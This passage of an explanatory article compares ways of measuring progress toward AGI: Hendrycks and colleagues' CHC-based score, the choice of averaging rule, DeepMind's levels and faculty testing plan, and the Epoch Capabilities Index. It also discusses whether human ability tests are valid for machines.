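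| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting fixed questions. Some parts have exact pass marks. On a puzzle test of finding patterns, a system earns no points below the human average, half the points from the 50th percentile and full points from the 90th. Elsewhere, graders use judgement. This lets them switch to better tests as these appear, which makes it harder for developers to train models for specific questions, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

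GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on the test conditions. Graders must ask their questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Hendrycks and colleagues say this separates lasting memory from a long context, which they regard as a workaround. They don't say whether an agent's own notes count as an external tool. GPT-6 Astra can keep such notes in OpenAI's coding tool, and newer agents improve with practice on some tasks. If graders allowed the notes, an agent might earn points for remembering a user's preferences a week later.

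Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model. In August, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is out of date. Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't change it by much, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark to the card-sorting task, which is worth one point out of 100.

One co-author, Adam Khoja, estimates a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as significant as the first reasoning models. Khoja later said newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

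### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

If an AI scores 90% in nine areas and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is zero because one score is zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes low scores even more.

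| Scores in the ten areas | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| All ten at 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With a pass mark of 80%, the first system would pass under the arithmetic mean but get the lowest possible score under the other two. The arithmetic mean also ranks it above the system that scores 75% in everything, while the geometric mean ranks it below.

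Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for stricter averaging because strength in one ability can't make up for the complete absence of another. A system with no lasting memory can't compensate by being better at calculus. He uses a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The x's are the scores in the n areas, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's overall score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

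Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean exactly zero. He gets 16% because he replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. If he replaced them with 1% instead, the same scores would give 39%. The replacement value is a technical detail unrelated to GPT-5's abilities, so it shouldn't change the result so much.

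Strict averages also exaggerate small improvements in the weakest area. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% rather than zero in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise only three points, from 58% (an earlier GPT-5 total) to 61%, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to 55%. Gaining memory storage for the first time might well be that important, but the geometric mean would rise just as much if any other area improved from zero to 30%.

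Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This isn't convincing, because GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and few people would conclude that it was 96% of the way to AGI.

A stricter rule, such as the geometric mean, can also exclude people who clearly have general intelligence. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their overall score zero. The formula would treat a person who could form no new memories the same way, although that gap would make almost any job a struggle. Someone still has to decide which abilities are essential.

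Other proposals combine scores differently. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires a minimum in every family. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with no body would score 50% even if it were perfect at everything else. The Marcus–Brundage bet requires eight tasks out of ten, so it tolerates two complete failures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that CHC supplies the list of abilities, but test designers still choose the weights, memory conditions and averaging rule at their discretion.

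### Two frameworks from Google DeepMind

DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI grade a system's performance separately from its breadth, without taking an average. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. Because the thresholds apply only to most tasks, a system can reach a high level despite failing completely at some. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. They propose five degrees.

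DeepMind's newer framework is closer to a testing plan. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

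Choosing which abilities to list has a similar effect to weighting them. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a whole faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give understanding other people's beliefs two points out of 100 and spread other social skills across several areas. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed ten points, while Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

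Under DeepMind's plan, testers would give an AI a wide range of hidden tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the share of people the AI outperformed, without combining the results into one score. The tested system would include its built-in tools, so notes could count as memory.

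Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and give no results for a real one. One of the three outperforms the median person on all ten faculties, which few people could do. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people would meet that standard.

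Much of the plan depends on tests that didn't exist when DeepMind published it in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They also noted that many good tests were public, so models might have seen them in training. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, to build tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The plan also needs a large human sample for every faculty to calculate the percentiles.

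### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses statistics to estimate a single number for each model's general capability from existing benchmark results. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

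The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose models A and B both take an easy benchmark, and models B and C both take a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the index can still compare them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

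C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The original ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly high α, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on it and one with an ECI of 150 about 72%. The program estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark together, by searching for values that fit the known scores.

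The fitted values have no natural units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two models. A system with an ECI of 300 therefore wouldn't be twice as intelligent as one with an ECI of 150.

The scale has no AGI mark because it is built only from AI models' scores. Giving people the same benchmarks would not solve this, because the index ranks tasks by how hard they are for AI. An ordinary adult might solve a visual puzzle near the top of the scale and fail a chemistry question far below it, so no single point would describe that person well.

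The index is much better at showing the pace of change, because it can still be used to compare models after individual benchmarks saturate. Anthropic calculates its own version. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which gives approximate values read from Anthropic's documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 152 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April. These scores show rapid progress, but not how far the models still were from general intelligence.

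Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an analysis in which a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests. This factor could reflect something like general intelligence, or only that developers who spend more on training get better results on everything they train for. Either way, a factor drawn from five tests can't reveal a weakness that none of them measures.

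### Do tests made for people work on machines?

The most serious objection to the lists of human abilities is that their tests may lack construct validity for machines. Psychologists identified those abilities from patterns in people's scores, so a test that isolates one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. For example, asking a person to repeat a list of words tests a memory that holds only a few items, but a language model can copy the list from its context.

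Khoja and Hiscott give an example of a test that makes AI look worse than it is. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. The leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions, which put them ahead of most people. The image version had mainly tested the models' vision. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by giving half the points for such puzzles to a verbal version.

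Burnell and colleagues reply to the broader objection by judging a system on what it can accomplish, whatever process it uses. On this view, an AI that reliably remembers what its user told it last month has a good memory, even if that memory works nothing like a human's. They also recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task, so that the score doesn't depend on a trick that works in only one format.

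This is a good answer for the tasks in the test, but researchers measure a faculty to predict how a system will do on tasks outside it. Those predictions rest on patterns found in people, which, as with the bar exam, may not hold for AI. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to establish how scores on each faculty relate to real-world performance. Researchers could give 20 agents the planning tests, put them through simulated workdays, and check whether the better planners completed more of the work.

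### When a profile tells more than a total

A high enough total rules out serious gaps. With ten equally weighted areas, an arithmetic mean of 98% guarantees at least 80% in every area, and a mean of 95% guarantees at least 50%. At 90% or below, one area could be at zero. Khoja's 95% threshold would therefore exclude a system with no memory storage, but not one with half the required memory storage ability. GPT-5's total is 57%, so its weakest area could be anywhere from zero to 57%.

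A total is also useful for tracking progress between models with similar strengths, as the ECI does. For judging whether a system has general intelligence, a profile is better whenever the scores are uneven, because the disagreement is usually about which abilities are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile alongside the total, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by "amnesia". An employer would also want the profile. For example, a theatre company needs a bookings assistant who can remember which venue never answers email, but doesn't need one who can judge musical pitch.

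Testers still need a rule for deciding which gaps in a profile are too large. Requiring a score above the human median on every faculty would fail most people. A fairer rule would set a low minimum for each faculty, such as the first percentile of adults, and require roughly median performance overall. At most 1% of people would fall below the minimum on any one faculty, so at least 90% would meet all ten minimums. Testers could make exceptions for senses such as hearing, which people can lack and still be generally intelligent. An AI that couldn't store new memories would still fail, however good it was at mathematics.
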